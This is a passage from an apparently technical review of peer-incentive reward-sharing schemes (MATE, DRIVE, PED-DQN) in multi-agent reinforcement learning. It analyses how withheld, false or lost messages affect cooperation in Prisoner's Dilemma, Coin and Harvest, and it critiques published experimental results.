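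A benefits most from ignoring all tokens while still sending them. As in the crude scheme described earlier, A can then defect and keep B cooperating without lying. With x = 1.2, for instance, B gets −3 + 1.2 = −1.8 for cooperating with a defector and −2 for defecting. The larger token removes B's incentive to defect when A defects, so B keeps cooperating while A exploits it.

Withholding responses, by contrast, gains A nothing. While A cooperates, B then gets 0 from either action, because A's thanks are its only incentive to cooperate. B's cooperation is worth 2 points a round to A, and A's responses help secure it without lowering A's payoff.

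Random loss weakens all of these messages at once. Suppose both agents follow the protocol and each message vanishes with probability p. A response needs two successful deliveries, its own and that of the request it answers. With a token of 1, B's lead while A cooperates is

(1 − p) + 2(1 − p)² − 1,

which stays positive until half of all messages vanish. While A defects, B's lead is −p, which is negative as soon as any messages vanish at all. A larger token restores the missing margin: x has to be at least 1/(1 − p), or about 1.11 for a loss of one message in ten. Even without a larger token, a loss of that size does little harm to a learner whose partner cooperates half the time. Its average lead falls from 1 to 0.71.

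Withholding reports is more tempting in DRIVE than in MATE. In DRIVE, the neighbour's response is its average reward minus the reward stated in the request. The requester adds the response to its reward and the neighbour subtracts it, so in the Prisoner's Dilemma the exploiter ends up with S and the victim with T. Altmann and colleagues' table shows that the exploiter keeps T, and the victim S, if the exploiter sends no request or the victim sends no response. They argue that withholding requests still brings no stable advantage, because the agent loses the benefits of mutual shaping. But in the Prisoner's Dilemma there are no such benefits to lose, because two steady cooperators have equal rewards and their responses are therefore zero. An agent that withholds its requests gains T − R = 1 by defecting against a cooperator. In MATE, the same agent would give up an acceptance worth x. The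 bonus that MATE gives cooperators at every step moves their rewards away from those of the game, but it also gives agents a reason to keep sending requests.

### Three kinds of liar

The next three agents learn from all the tokens they receive and follow the protocol, except that they lie in what they send. One rejects every request, one accepts every request, and one sends a request after every step, however badly the step went.

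| A's lie | Both cooperate | Only A defects | Only B defects | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always rejects | 1, −1 | −1, −2 | −2, −1 | −2, −2 |
| Always accepts | 1, 1 | −1, −2 | −2, 1 | −2, −2 |
| Always thanks | 1, 1 | −1, −2 | −1, 0 | −1, −1 |

(In the last cell, B accepts A's request because the token lifts its reward from −2 to −1, the reward with which cooperators pass the test. If B rejected it, A would get −3 and B's reward would be the same.)

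If A always rejects, B gets −1 whether it cooperates with A or exploits it. If A always accepts, B gets 1 either way. B's shaped rewards differ by 2 between the two cases, but cooperation's lead over exploitation is 0 in both. While A cooperates, B passes its test and sends a request whether it cooperates or defects, so a response that never varies adds the same amount to both rewards and leaves the lead unchanged. Only A's request still offsets greed, because B gets it only by cooperating.

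Constant thanks remove the other part of the incentive. B now gets A's token even after exploiting A, so its lead from cooperating while A cooperates falls from 2 to 1. B also gets the token when both defect, so putting up with exploitation no longer gains it anything from A's thanks, and its lead while A defects falls from 0 to −1. B has the same leads when A sends no requests at all.

A message therefore has the same effect on B's choice as silence if B receives it regardless of what B does. The results for any token size can be grouped on this basis, as long as the victim still rejects the exploiter's request.

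| What A does | B's lead while A cooperates | B's lead while A defects |
|---|---|---|
| Sends every message correctly, whether or not it learns from B's | 3x − (T − R) | x − (P − S) |
| Sends no requests, or sends one after every step | 2x − (T − R) | −(P − S) |
| Sends no responses, or always sends the same one | x − (T − R) | x − (P − S) |
| Sends nothing | −(T − R) | −(P − S) |

A larger token can make up for uninformative responses because x appears in both leads in that row, and in this game any token above 1 is enough. Changing the token's size can't make up for uninformative requests, because B's lead while A defects doesn't depend on x.

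Lies that depend on B's action can do more harm than silence. If A accepts when B exploits it and rejects when B cooperates, B gets R + x − x = −1 for cooperating and T + x = 1 for exploiting A. B therefore gets 2 less by cooperating than by exploiting A, compared with 1 less in the original game.

None of these lies benefits A in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A earns 2 more when B cooperates, whatever A does, and every lie either lowers B's lead or leaves it unchanged. Honest messages already give B the strongest incentive to cooperate that the protocol allows, because B receives both tokens when it cooperates with A and a rejection without thanks when it exploits A. A selfish agent therefore has reason to send honest messages and to ignore the ones it receives. There is more scope for profitable lies in Coin.

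### One voice among many

With more than two agents, the effect of a lie also depends on the aggregation rule, which combines the messages of several neighbours into one number. Suppose an agent sends a request to each of its eleven neighbours. The table compares the response terms that different rules produce if all eleven accept and if one rejects.

| Rule | Eleven acceptances | Ten acceptances, one rejection | Fall |
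|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum (MATE) | x | −x | 2x |
| Mean | x | 0.82x | 0.18x |
| Median | x | x | 0 |
| Sum | 11x | 9x | 2x |

Taking the minimum protects a lone dissatisfied neighbour, as Phan and colleagues intended, and Altmann and colleagues use it in DRIVE for the same reason. When an agent that has just lost a coin sends the rejection, the minimum penalises the thief in full, the mean deducts less than a fifth of a token, and the median has no effect.

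But under the same rule, a single agent that lies by rejecting every request keeps the minimum at −x for all its neighbours at every step, so the honest responses of the other ten no longer matter. In the three-player Coin example, suppose the bystander, agent 3, always rejects. With a token of 1, agent 1 gets 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 for taking agent 2's coin and 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 for leaving it. Agent 1 therefore again gains 1 by taking the coin, even though agent 2 honestly rejects the theft. With the mean of the two responses, agent 1 would get 1 either way. With their sum, it would get 0 for taking the coin and 1 for leaving it.

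The sum resists this liar because a constant rejection subtracts the same amount from every total, so the differences between totals depend only on the other responses. As described earlier, however, the sum's size grows with the group, and many approvals can outweigh one serious harm. A lone victim and a lone liar both send −x, so a rule that only counts acceptances and rejections cannot protect the victim without also giving the liar influence. Dropping the lowest response, for example, would remove one liar's influence but also leave a single victim unprotected.

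Agents send requests only when they pass their test. A liar that rejects every request therefore also makes its neighbours lose x after steps that went well, but not after steps that went badly.

Even without liars, the minimum becomes less informative as groups grow. Suppose each of the other ten neighbours has a probability d of rejecting for reasons unrelated to the agent's action. Harming the eleventh neighbour changes the minimum only if all ten of the others accept, so the expected penalty is 2x(1 − d)¹⁰. With d = 0.1, the expected penalty is 0.70x, still well above the 0.18x under the mean. The two penalties are equal when d is about 0.21, and above that the mean deters harm better.

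MATE combines requests, which are messages of thanks, by taking their maximum, so one agent can disable this signal by sending a request after every step. This makes little difference in a large group, because some neighbour almost always has cause to send a request. If each of eleven neighbours passes its test half the time, independently of the others, no request arrives in only one step out of 2,048. In large groups the incentive to cooperate therefore comes almost entirely from the responses, which a single agent can veto. With two players, however, an agent's protection from exploitation comes from the requests.

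A lying acceptor is less dangerous because its acceptance has no effect on the minimum if anyone else rejects. It does damage mainly when it is the only victim. The same holds for a neighbour that withholds its response. Suppose agent 2 in the Coin example sends requests as usual but never responds. If agent 1 takes agent 2's coin, agent 3 accepts agent 1's request because the theft didn't affect agent 3. Agent 1 then gets 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 for taking the coin and 2 for leaving it.

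For DRIVE, Altmann and colleagues derive a condition under which withheld responses do not matter. A defector that sends its requests is still penalised if at least one complying neighbour answers truthfully. In a network, every agent therefore needs at least one complying neighbour. If all agents can reach one another, two complying agents are enough: the defector itself and one other to answer it. This works because any neighbour that has been doing worse than the defector responds negatively, whether or not the defector harmed it. The condition doesn't carry over to MATE, where an unharmed neighbour accepts the request, so the harmed neighbour itself has to answer.

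The condition ensures that defectors receive a penalty, but it does not ensure that cooperators receive a smaller one, and without that difference an agent has no reason to cooperate. Altmann and colleagues acknowledge that, because DRIVE also uses a minimum, a false response can impose an unjustified penalty on an honest requester and may undermine cooperation.

They add that no peer-incentive scheme based on self-reports can punish an agent that always defects and never sends requests. This is true of MATE and DRIVE, where penalties come only as answers to requests, but not of PED-DQN, where agents broadcast their ratings without waiting for a request. A silent defector in PED-DQN still receives bad ratings and can escape their effect only by refusing to learn from them.

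### Exaggerated ratings in PED-DQN

PED-DQN agents learn from the mean of their peers' ratings, weighted by β. Averaging dilutes a false rating, but a liar can compensate by sending a larger number, because Hostallero and colleagues' training algorithm does not limit the size of a rating.

Suppose an agent has eleven peers, β is 1, and one of the agent's actions lowers the payoff of each of ten honest peers by 1 point. They rate that action −1 and the alternative 0. The eleventh peer falsely rates the harmful action +21 and the alternative 0. The harmful action then gets a mean rating of (−10 + 21)/11 = +1, so the agent is rewarded for it despite ten accurate negative ratings. A false rating of +10 would have cancelled those ratings. In general, one liar outweighs all the honest peers when the difference between its ratings of two actions exceeds the sum of the honest peers' differences.

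To change which action the recipient prefers, a lie must depend on what the recipient does. A peer that sends +21 after every step adds about 1.9 to the reward for both actions, so the choice between them stays the same. Such a lie could still matter in games where the agent can move out of the liar's range, because staying close would add about 1.9 a step. To send different ratings for different actions, the liar needs some sign of what the recipient did. In the Prisoner's Dilemma its own reward is enough, and in Coin it can see who took the coin. Hostallero and colleagues' method estimates the average rating for each combination of observation and action, which filters out noise unrelated to the agent's behaviour but preserves a lie that consistently depends on that behaviour.

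With a single peer, exaggeration can strengthen cooperation. In Hostallero and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent gains 1 by defecting and its partner loses 3, so honest ratings make cooperation better for the agent by 3 − 1 = 2. If the partner multiplies all its ratings by k, this advantage becomes 3k − 1. Cooperation therefore remains the better choice however much the partner exaggerates, and defection becomes better only if the partner understates its losses to less than a third of their true size.

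Exaggeration does harm when it discourages behaviour that benefits the group. In four-player Coin, suppose one agent sends a rating of −a whenever a particular target takes a coin, even one of the target's own colour. Taking a coin of its own colour harms nobody, so the other two agents send 0. With β = 1, the target then gets 1 − a/3 for the coin. If a is above 3, this reward is negative and the target learns to leave its own coins alone, so the liar faces less competition for the remaining coins.

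PED-DQN does keep such lies from spreading through the ratings, because peer ratings never reach the Mission network. A lie can change what an agent does but not how it judges its own situation. In MATE, false tokens also affect the recipient's later messages, because they enter the value estimate it uses in its tests. An agent that receives false tokens comes to expect them, and more of its steps then fall short of that estimate.

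The recipient could limit the damage by clipping ratings, which means replacing any rating outside the range −c to c with the nearest endpoint. With c = 1, the liar in the first example could do the most damage by rating the harmful action +1 and the alternative −1. The mean ratings would then be −9/11 for the harmful action and −1/11 for the alternative, so the harmful action would still be rated 8/11 lower. Clipping therefore protects a large honest majority from a lone liar if many peers feel the harm.

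Clipping ratings at ±c doesn't settle the case in which only one peer sends a negative rating. In four-player Coin, clipping at c = 1 changes the victim's rating from −2 to −1, which averages to −1/3 over three peers. The theft gains the thief 1 point, so deterring it now requires β above 3, up from 1.5 without clipping. But at β = 3, a liar's clipped rating of −1 also takes away 1 point, which is all the collector gains from a coin of its own colour. Choosing c = 2 and β = 1.5 gives the same result. Once β is large enough for one victim to deter a thief, one liar can deter an honest collector, and the liar can double the effect by sending +c whenever the collector leaves a coin alone. Replacing the mean with the median would remove the liar's influence, but also the victim's, because the median of −2, 0 and 0 is 0. Hostallero and colleagues leave smarter ways of combining ratings to future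 work.

### Where the payoff tables stop applying

The MATE tables depend on which outcomes pass the test, and those outcomes change as agents learn what to expect. With a token of 1, the assumed pattern holds if an agent expects a payoff above −2 and at most −1 per round. Two players who choose at random average −1.5 from the game alone and −1 with tokens included, so the pattern fits agents that are still exploring.

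The TD-based test may not suit agents with settled habits. A well-trained value function predicts what usually happens, so the TD residual is close to zero whether the habit is good or bad. Two agents that always defect each get −2 a round. With γ = 0.95, and ignoring the end of the episode, each has an expected return of −2/0.05 = −40. The TD residual is −2 + 0.95 × (−40) + 40 = 0, which counts as a pass. They therefore thank each other and accept, as they would with the reward-based test, and each gets a shaped reward of P + 2x = 0. An agent that switched to cooperation would get S + x = −2. Cooperating against a defector now earns 2 less than defecting, compared with 1 less in the original game, so the scheme strengthens the incentive to keep defecting.

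These mutual thanks can't continue indefinitely. As the agents learn to expect tokens, an environmental reward of −2 falls short of what they expect, and they stop sending requests until their expectations fall again. Settled cooperators who expect tokens also stop thanking each other, because an environmental reward of −1 fails the test. If an exploiter's reward of 0 still passes, its victim can reject its request, and B then gains R − (T − x) = 0 by cooperating rather than defecting while A cooperates, instead of the 2 given in the table. If expectations have risen above 0, the exploiter fails the test too, sends no request and avoids the penalty. MATE agents with the TD-based test did learn to cooperate in Phan and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma, so these effects needn't prevent cooperation, but the payoff matrix alone can't explain how cooperation lasts.

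Best replies also show only which way a partner's current behaviour pushes a learner, and the partner is learning too. Altmann and colleagues stress that DRIVE changes incentives without guaranteeing that learning converges. Suppose, for example, that agent A withholds its DRIVE requests and agent B complies. When B cooperates, A does best by defecting, which earns it 0 instead of −1. When B defects, A does best by cooperating, because B's request then leads to a transfer that leaves A with 0 and B with −3. B does best by copying A's action. Whatever actions they start with, at least one agent has reason to change, so they may keep cycling between cooperation and defection.

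## Experiments with non-participating agents and lost messages

The main experimental evidence on missing reports comes from two tests of MATE by Phan and colleagues, one in which a single agent departed from the protocol and one in which every agent complied but messages failed at random. Both tests used four agents in Coin and twelve in Harvest, with the TD-based version of MATE and a token of 1. Each setting had 20 training runs of 5,000 epochs, with ten episodes per epoch. MATE messages change the rewards that agents learn from but are not inputs to any policy, so a missing message does harm only through what agents learn over many episodes.

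### One deviating agent

The deviating agent left the protocol, sent no requests, or sent every message but ignored the responses. The results in Coin followed the order that the payoff analysis predicts.

| Deviation | Efficiency in Coin | Own-coin rate in Coin |
|---|---|---|
| None | Highest | Highest |
| Ignores responses | Slightly above LIO | Above LIO |
| Sends no requests | Below LIO, above naive learning | Above LIO |
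| Leaves the protocol | Lowest of the three, above naive learning | Lowest of the three, above naive learning |

One non-participant therefore did not return the group to where it would have been without MATE.

The no-request runs had a lower efficiency than LIO but a higher own-coin rate. Phan and colleagues take this as a sign that agents were holding back from other agents' coins. The rules of Coin suggest otherwise. A coin adds 1 to the group's total if its collector has the same colour. Any other coin subtracts 1, because the collector gains 1 and the owner loses 2. If agents collect C coins and the own-coin rate is p, efficiency is

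C(2p − 1),

which is negative whenever p is below one half. LIO's own-coin rate in four-player Coin was only 0.3 to 0.4, so its efficiency should have been negative. A group with a higher own-coin rate can have a lower efficiency than LIO only if its own rate is also below one half and it collects more coins. In the no-request runs, then, agents probably collected more coins than LIO agents did, and most of those coins still belonged to someone else. (The formula is exact for a single run and only approximate for averages over 20 runs.)

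Much of the damage may come from the deviator's own coin-taking rather than its silence. Under all three deviations the deviator escapes every penalty, so it has the same reason as a naive learner to take any coin it can reach. Suppose the other three agents take only coins of their own colour, and agents that want the same coin are equally likely to get it. The deviator then takes every coin of its own colour, which is a quarter of the coins, and half of the rest. The own-coin rate falls from 1 to 0.625, and the group's total falls from 1 to 0.25 per coin. If all four agents took every coin they could, the own-coin rate would be 0.25 and the total −0.5. A single deviator therefore moves the group halfway from full cooperation to full defection on both measures, even if the other agents don't change their behaviour.

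Silence adds to this by changing what the others learn. In the earlier Coin example, with a token of 1, an expected reward of 0 and a fourth agent added, an agent gets 2 for leaving another agent's coin alone and 1 for taking it when everyone complies, so leaving it is better by 1. If one of the other three has left the protocol, taking that agent's coin brings no rejection and earns 3. Agents in Coin can't tell which of the others owns a coin, so they learn from the average for taking one, which is (1 + 1 + 3)/3 = 5/3. The advantage of leaving the coin falls to 1/3. It stays at 1 if the deviator only sends no requests or ignores responses, because such an agent still rejects requests after it has lost a coin. This fits the findings that leaving the protocol did the most damage and that the group still did better than naive learners.

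The calculation doesn't explain why ignoring responses did less damage than sending no requests. The deviator's own shaped reward is the same in both cases, and an honest agent with two other honest neighbours will usually receive a request from one of them. Phan and colleagues attribute the difference to "niceness", their word for opening an exchange with a reward. The deviator's requests would matter on steps when both other neighbours fail their tests, which is fairly likely in such a small group. The difference may also be small, since one result was only slightly above LIO's and the other was somewhere below it.

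Phan and colleagues compare whole groups and do not report how much the deviator itself earned in Coin, so the experiment does not show whether deviating benefits the deviator. In the simple model above it does. The deviator earns 0.625 per coin instead of the 0.25 it would earn by complying, while each of the other three loses 0.125. The gain disappears if the others start taking every coin too, because every agent then ends up at −0.125. A selfish agent therefore has most to gain by sending every message correctly and ignoring the responses, which was the least harmful of the three deviations for the group.

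### Why Harvest showed no loss

In Harvest, all three deviations gave about the same results as full compliance. Phan and colleagues attribute this to the range of communication. Coin agents exchange messages with everyone, so a deviation can affect the whole group, whereas Harvest agents exchange messages only with those they can see.

But the two games also differ in size, with four agents in Coin and twelve in Harvest. An honest agent in Coin has three neighbours, so a third of its incoming messages should come from the one deviator. An honest agent in Harvest has eleven potential neighbours. If each is equally likely to be in view, one message in eleven should come from the deviator on average, whether the agent can see two neighbours at a time or all eleven. A short range concentrates the loss on agents near the deviator, so an agent with two neighbours in view can lose half of its messages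 while the deviator is one of them.

The number of victims also matters. When an agent takes another's coin, only the owner has reason to reject its request, so the owner's silence removes the whole penalty. In Harvest, stripping a patch of apples harms everyone who feeds there, so if one agent stays silent, another can still send the rejection. Harvest agents can also tag a greedy neighbour, which removes it from play without any messages. A deviator in Harvest takes apples one at a time from a shared stock, whereas taking another agent's coin subtracts 2 from the owner's reward.

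The experiment can't separate these explanations, because range, group size and the type of harm all change together. For now, group size is at least as good an explanation as local communication. Testing three deviators in twelve-player Harvest would match the share of deviators in Coin. Letting each MATE agent in Harvest message all eleven others would isolate the effect of range, as would restricting the range in a larger version of Coin. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not systematically vary neighbourhood size.

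### Unreliable messages

In the second test, each of the four steps in an exchange (sending the request, receiving it, sending the response and receiving it) failed with probability δ, independently for every pair of agents and at every time step. Phan and colleagues trained MATE and LIO at δ = 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 and compared their performance at the end of training with that of naive learners and random movers, neither of which uses messages.

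| Measure | MATE | LIO |
|---|---|---|
| Coin: efficiency | Falls as δ rises, but never below zero | Falls as δ rises, and is below random play at 0.8 |
| Coin: own-coin rate | At least 0.5 at every δ | 0.3 to 0.4 with high variance, and just above 0.3 at 0.8 |
| Harvest: efficiency, sustainability and peace | Fairly steady up to 0.4, with a significant drop at 0.8, but still the best of the four methods | Decline slightly as δ rises, but stay above random play |
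| Harvest: equality | Below random play at 0.8 | Below naive learning at 0.4 and less |

Both methods stayed more efficient than naive learning in Coin at every failure rate. MATE's two results in Coin are equivalent, because by the formula above, efficiency is at least zero exactly when the own-coin rate is at least one half. The formula also explains how LIO could do worse than random movers at δ = 0.8 despite a higher own-coin rate. LIO's agents and random movers both lose reward on the average coin, but trained agents collect more coins and so lose more in total.

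The published article contradicts itself about Harvest. The results section describes MATE as relatively robust for δ ≥ 0.4, while the discussion says that failure rates of up to 40% do not affect the whole system. Only the second statement is compatible with the drop at δ = 0.8, so the first is presumably a misprint. The discussion also concludes that MATE keeps its superior level of cooperation when communication fails with a probability of 80%. This is mostly right if "superior" means better than LIO and naive learning, since MATE still led on three of the four measures in Harvest. But MATE performed significantly worse than at δ = 0.4, and its rewards were more unequal than those of agents moving at random, so its lead over the other methods is weak evidence that cooperation survived.

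Phan and colleagues conclude that LIO's performance in Harvest deteriorates at much lower failure rates than MATE's, because LIO depends on communication with all agents, but they describe the decline as slight in their results section. Lost messages also can't have caused LIO's low equality, which was already below that of naive learners when every message arrived. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of local versus global communication, because a single LIO reward in Harvest was at most 0.25, whereas a MATE token was worth 1, and LIO has no penalties.

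### How often a message gets through

The failure rate δ applies separately to sending and receiving each message, so the share of messages lost is higher than δ. A request reaches the neighbour with probability (1 − δ)², because it must be both sent and received successfully. The neighbour can answer only if the request arrives, and the response must also be sent and received, so the original sender gets a response with probability (1 − δ)⁴. At δ = 0.4, about 36% of attempted requests reach the neighbour, and about 13% result in a response that reaches the original sender.

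The table applies this to the payoff calculations for MATE. The fourth column gives the token needed in the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma used earlier. The last column gives the payoff advantage of leaving another agent's coin alone over taking it in four-player Coin, with a token of 1.

| δ | Requests that arrive | Responses that arrive | Token needed, Prisoner's Dilemma | Lead of restraint, Coin |
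|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | +1 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 1.23 | +0.34 |
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 1.56 | −0.10 |
| 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.13 | 2.78 | −0.59 |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.0016 | 25 | −0.96 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the token must be at least 1/(1 − δ)², because only the defector's request compensates an agent that cooperates with a defector. As calculated earlier, an agent with a token of 1 no longer benefits from cooperating with a cooperator when half of all messages are lost. This happens at a δ of about 0.29.

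The figures for Coin depend mostly on the owner's response. Write a for the probability that a request arrives, so that a response arrives with probability a². If the owner's response arrives, it is +1 when the agent left the coin and −1 when it took it. If it doesn't arrive, the response term is the same in both cases. The owner's response thus contributes 2a² to the lead. The owner also sends a request only if its coin was left alone, but this matters only when that request arrives and those of the other two neighbours do not, which adds a(1 − a)². Subtracting the 1 that the agent gains from the coin itself gives

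lead = 2a² + a(1 − a)² − 1.

The lead reaches zero when δ is about 0.17. This agrees well with Phan and colleagues' report that cooperation in Coin already drops at a failure rate of 10%. A larger token could make up for some of the loss, and about 1.11 would be enough at δ = 0.2. At δ = 0.4, the token would have to be about 2.46, but a token of 2 or more fully compensates an owner who has lost a coin, so the owner accepts the thief's request and the penalty disappears. By this calculation, no fixed token would protect coins at that failure rate.

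Harvest offers more protection because several neighbours can send the same signal. MATE uses the largest request, so an agent gets its token if any one request arrives. With five neighbours who all send one, the probability of this is 0.89 at δ = 0.4 but only 0.18 at δ = 0.8. Rejections are similarly protected when several neighbours suffer from the same overharvesting. If three of them reject a request that all three should have received, the probability that at least one rejection gets back is 0.34 at δ = 0.4 and 0.005 at δ = 0.8. Harvest also seems to need less incentive, since MATE worked there with a token of 0.5. These effects would produce the observed pattern, in which performance holds up to δ = 0.4 and then drops.

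In Coin at δ = 0.8, LIO performed poorly, as expected, but MATE's own-coin rate was still at least one half, which is much harder to explain. This rate was apparently higher than in the runs where every message arrived and one agent sent no requests. The environment gives the collector a reward of 1 for a coin of any colour, so a MATE agent can learn to prefer its own colour only from its peers' messages. At this failure rate, one request in 25 and one response in 625 would arrive, and taking another agent's coin would be worth 0.96 instead of 1. MATE agents should therefore behave almost exactly like naive learners.

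The program may have dropped fewer messages than the article describes, which others could check because Phan and colleagues have released their code. Alternatively, long-run effects that a one-step calculation leaves out may make a very sparse signal more useful than it appears. Agents that receive few tokens don't come to expect them, so they avoid the inflated expectations described earlier, and the messages they do exchange may be more informative. This could reduce the effect of moderate losses, but it can hardly make up for losing 624 out of 625 responses.

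It is also unclear how the program treats a request that gets no answer. MATE's formula adds nothing in that case, but in the pseudocode of the 2024 preprint, the response term starts at 1 once an agent has passed its test, and responses can only lower it, so an unanswered request counts as accepted. Phan and colleagues remark elsewhere that the protocol can't reward agents with no neighbours in view, which suggests that the program follows the formula. The difference doesn't affect the Prisoner's Dilemma thresholds, which depend on requests, and it can't explain the result at δ = 0.8, because a bonus for unanswered requests would be the same for coins of every colour.

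### Fewer ratings in PED-DQN

Hostallero and colleagues did not test PED-DQN with lost or withheld ratings, but they varied who rates whom in their resource-sharing game, which gives some indirect evidence. Eight agents sit in a ring, and each tries to hold a target number of gems. In every step, an agent shares gems with its neighbours, opens itself to receiving them, or closes. An agent loses reward according to how far it is from its target, and both sides of a transfer lose 1 per gem. The ring does best if agents that have reached their targets still let gems pass through to others, although doing so only lowers their own reward.

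Ratings from both immediate neighbours worked best. When agents received ratings only from the neighbour on their left, they permanently lost half of their ratings, and total reward was lower. This differs from random loss in two ways. An agent never learns how its actions affect the neighbour on its right, whereas under random loss every neighbour's rating arrives some of the time. The remaining rating also keeps its full strength, because the mean of one rating is that rating. The lower reward must therefore come from missing information, not a weaker incentive. Hostallero and colleagues give a similar explanation, that feedback from a single agent represents less of what is going on.

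Adding ratings from agents two places away also lowered total reward, even though it gave every agent four ratings instead of two. An agent in this game observes only the previous actions of its immediate neighbours, so it can't connect the additional ratings with anything it sees. The additional ratings also halve the weight of the two it can interpret. Losing a report can thus be harmless or even helpful if the report came from an agent that the recipient barely affects. Phan and colleagues dropped useful and useless messages at the same rate, so their experiment can't show this.

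How PED-DQN would cope with random loss depends on how recipients treat missing ratings, which nobody has had to settle while every rating arrives. If recipients average only the ratings they receive, the incentive keeps its size as long as at least one arrives. If they count missing ratings as zero, the incentive shrinks by the factor (1 − δ)². In the Prisoner's Dilemma that Hostallero and colleagues use, an agent gains 1 by defecting and its partner loses 3. With β = 1 and missing ratings counted as zero, cooperation leads by 3(1 − δ)² − 1, which stays positive until δ is about 0.42. A rating has to cross the channel only once, so PED-DQN avoids the double loss that affects responses in MATE, and a higher β could make up for the remaining loss. This is a calculation from the published rules, and no experiment has tested it.

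The single-network version of PED-DQN, described earlier, is a possible example of poor reports doing lasting damage. In the pursuit game, at least three predators must surround a prey to catch it, and rewards arrive only at the end of the episode. The single-network agents settled for saving energy instead of catching prey, and Hostallero and colleagues suggest that poor early ratings could have spread from agent to agent until the end of training.

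The paper offers this only as a possible cause, but results from the variant that sent raw rewards support it. Its agents also had a single network, but other agents' ratings can't distort a raw reward. These agents did learn to hunt, although more slowly than the full PED-DQN agents. They had no such advantage in the resource-sharing game, so distorted ratings seem to matter most in games like pursuit, where a group can settle on the wrong goal early and must coordinate to abandon it.

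### Later experiments

Studies from 2026 have repeated MATE's results under perfect conditions but have not extended the failure tests. Altmann and colleagues reran MATE in four-player Coin and twelve-player Harvest, with 20 runs of 4,000 epochs. All agents complied and all messages arrived. MATE and their own method, DRIVE, reached the highest levels of cooperation in both games, with DRIVE slightly ahead in Coin and MATE slightly ahead in Harvest. The paper discusses withheld requests, missing responses and false responses at length, but only by reasoning about payoffs.

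*Emergent Cooperation in Quantum Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Using Communication* (Kölle, Hager and colleagues, 2026) applied MATE to agents that learn with simulated quantum circuits instead of ordinary neural networks. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with 15 runs per method, agents using the TD-based test cooperated with each other in more than 87% of rounds. The reward-based test again did worse. The games had only two players, who followed the protocol and received every message. The paper states explicitly that an agent without responses gets a response term of zero, as MATE's formula implies. Both papers share authors with the 2024 study, so neither is an independent replication.

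Research on other kinds of communication between learning agents has tested failures more extensively. In *Communication-Enhanced Tutoring for Efficient Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), pairs of agents lost contact for a sequence of time steps, and learning remained strong with up to 60% of the connections down. *Networked Communication for Decentralised Cooperative Agents in Mean-Field Control* (2025) reports only small effects from communication failures. In one task, some groups did better with failures, probably because the failures allowed more diverse policies. In *Proxifield* (2026), agents in a group of 25 went offline permanently, with cumulative probabilities of up to 0.8, and the method under study kept the highest task reward of those compared.

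These results provide little evidence about peer incentives, because the messages in such systems help agents that already share a goal. Losing a message leaves an agent with less information but no new reason to act against the others, whereas losing a peer incentive gives it a reason to defect again. The experiments do show that failures can take forms that Phan and colleagues did not try, such as long interruptions and agents that disappear permanently. Phan and colleagues tested independent failures, which average out over an episode. An interruption that agents can recognise, for instance because it happens in a particular part of the map, would be worse, since an agent could learn to cooperate where messages arrive and defect where they don't.

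### Failures that remain untested

The MATE experiments never included more than one deviator, but calculations for Coin suggest that a second would matter a great deal. If two of the four agents have left the protocol, an honest agent gets an average of 2 whether it takes another agent's coin or leaves it, so it no longer has an incentive for restraint. Even if the two honest agents still took only their own coins, two agents that take everything would lower the group's total to about −0.17 per coin, compared with +0.25 for one. The finding that MATE with a deviator still does better than naive learning may therefore hold only for a single deviator, at least in a group of four.

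None of the deviators chose when to be silent. In Coin, an agent that withholds only its rejections would weaken the others' restraint as much as an agent that leaves the protocol, because taking its coins would go unpunished in both cases. The experiments also did not test agents that are silent towards only some neighbours, agents that cooperate until the others have learned restraint and then stop learning from their responses, or coalitions whose members could spare one another the penalties that outsiders receive. No agent lied in its responses either, although according to the earlier analysis, a single agent that rejects every request could cancel the incentive for restraint among all its neighbours.

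## When agents report different or false amounts

In the experiments on deviating agents and lost messages, every agent used the same token of 1. But a designer may choose the wrong amount, and agents may value events differently or misstate an amount on purpose. MEDIATE, DRIVE and SI-MATE let agents set the amounts, which makes the schemes easier to adapt to a new game but also gives a dishonest agent more to misreport.

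### Token size in Coin and Harvest

Phan and colleagues trained MATE agents with tokens of 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4. In four-player Coin, a token of 1 gave the highest efficiency and own-coin rate. With any other size, the group was less efficient than agents moving at random, although tokens of 0.5 and 2 gave a higher own-coin rate than random movement. By the efficiency formula given earlier, this can happen only if fewer than half of the coins went to agents of the matching colour. Every size did better than naive learning.

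A one-step calculation, which the paper does not make, fits this pattern. Suppose all four agents expect a reward of 0, and one of them can reach a coin of another agent's colour. If the agent leaves the coin, everyone passes the test and it gets 2x, where x is the token value. If it takes the coin, it gains 1 and the two bystanders still send it x. The coin's owner rejects the taker's request if −2 + x is below zero and accepts it otherwise.

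| Token | Reward for leaving the coin | Reward for taking it | Lead of restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | +1 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 1 | +2 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | −1 |
| 4 | 8 | 9 | −1 |

Below 0.5 the token can't outweigh the value of the coin, and from 2 upwards it fully compensates the owner, so the penalty disappears. The real limits are less sharp because the test also depends on what agents expect from later steps. The best token should therefore be somewhat below 2, but Phan and colleagues didn't try one of that size. In the MEDIATE paper, Altmann and colleagues tested eleven fixed tokens between 0 and 8, with five runs each, and found that 1.5 worked best with four and six agents. Mizuno, Namikoshi and Sakurai (2026), in *Social Influence-Based Mutual Acknowledgement Token Exchange*, also got higher efficiency with 1.5 than with 1 for four agents.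 Their study is a rare independent rerun of MATE, since none of the three worked on the original, but it used only five trials.

The "bribery" described earlier, in which one agent rewards the others for leaving it the coins, appeared with tokens above 1. Phan and colleagues had expected it mainly with tokens much larger than the game's heaviest penalty, which is 2 in Coin. One likely reason is that large tokens make the coins unimportant. With a token of 4, an agent that stands aside while everyone is content receives 8 per step, and collecting a coin of its own colour would add only 1.

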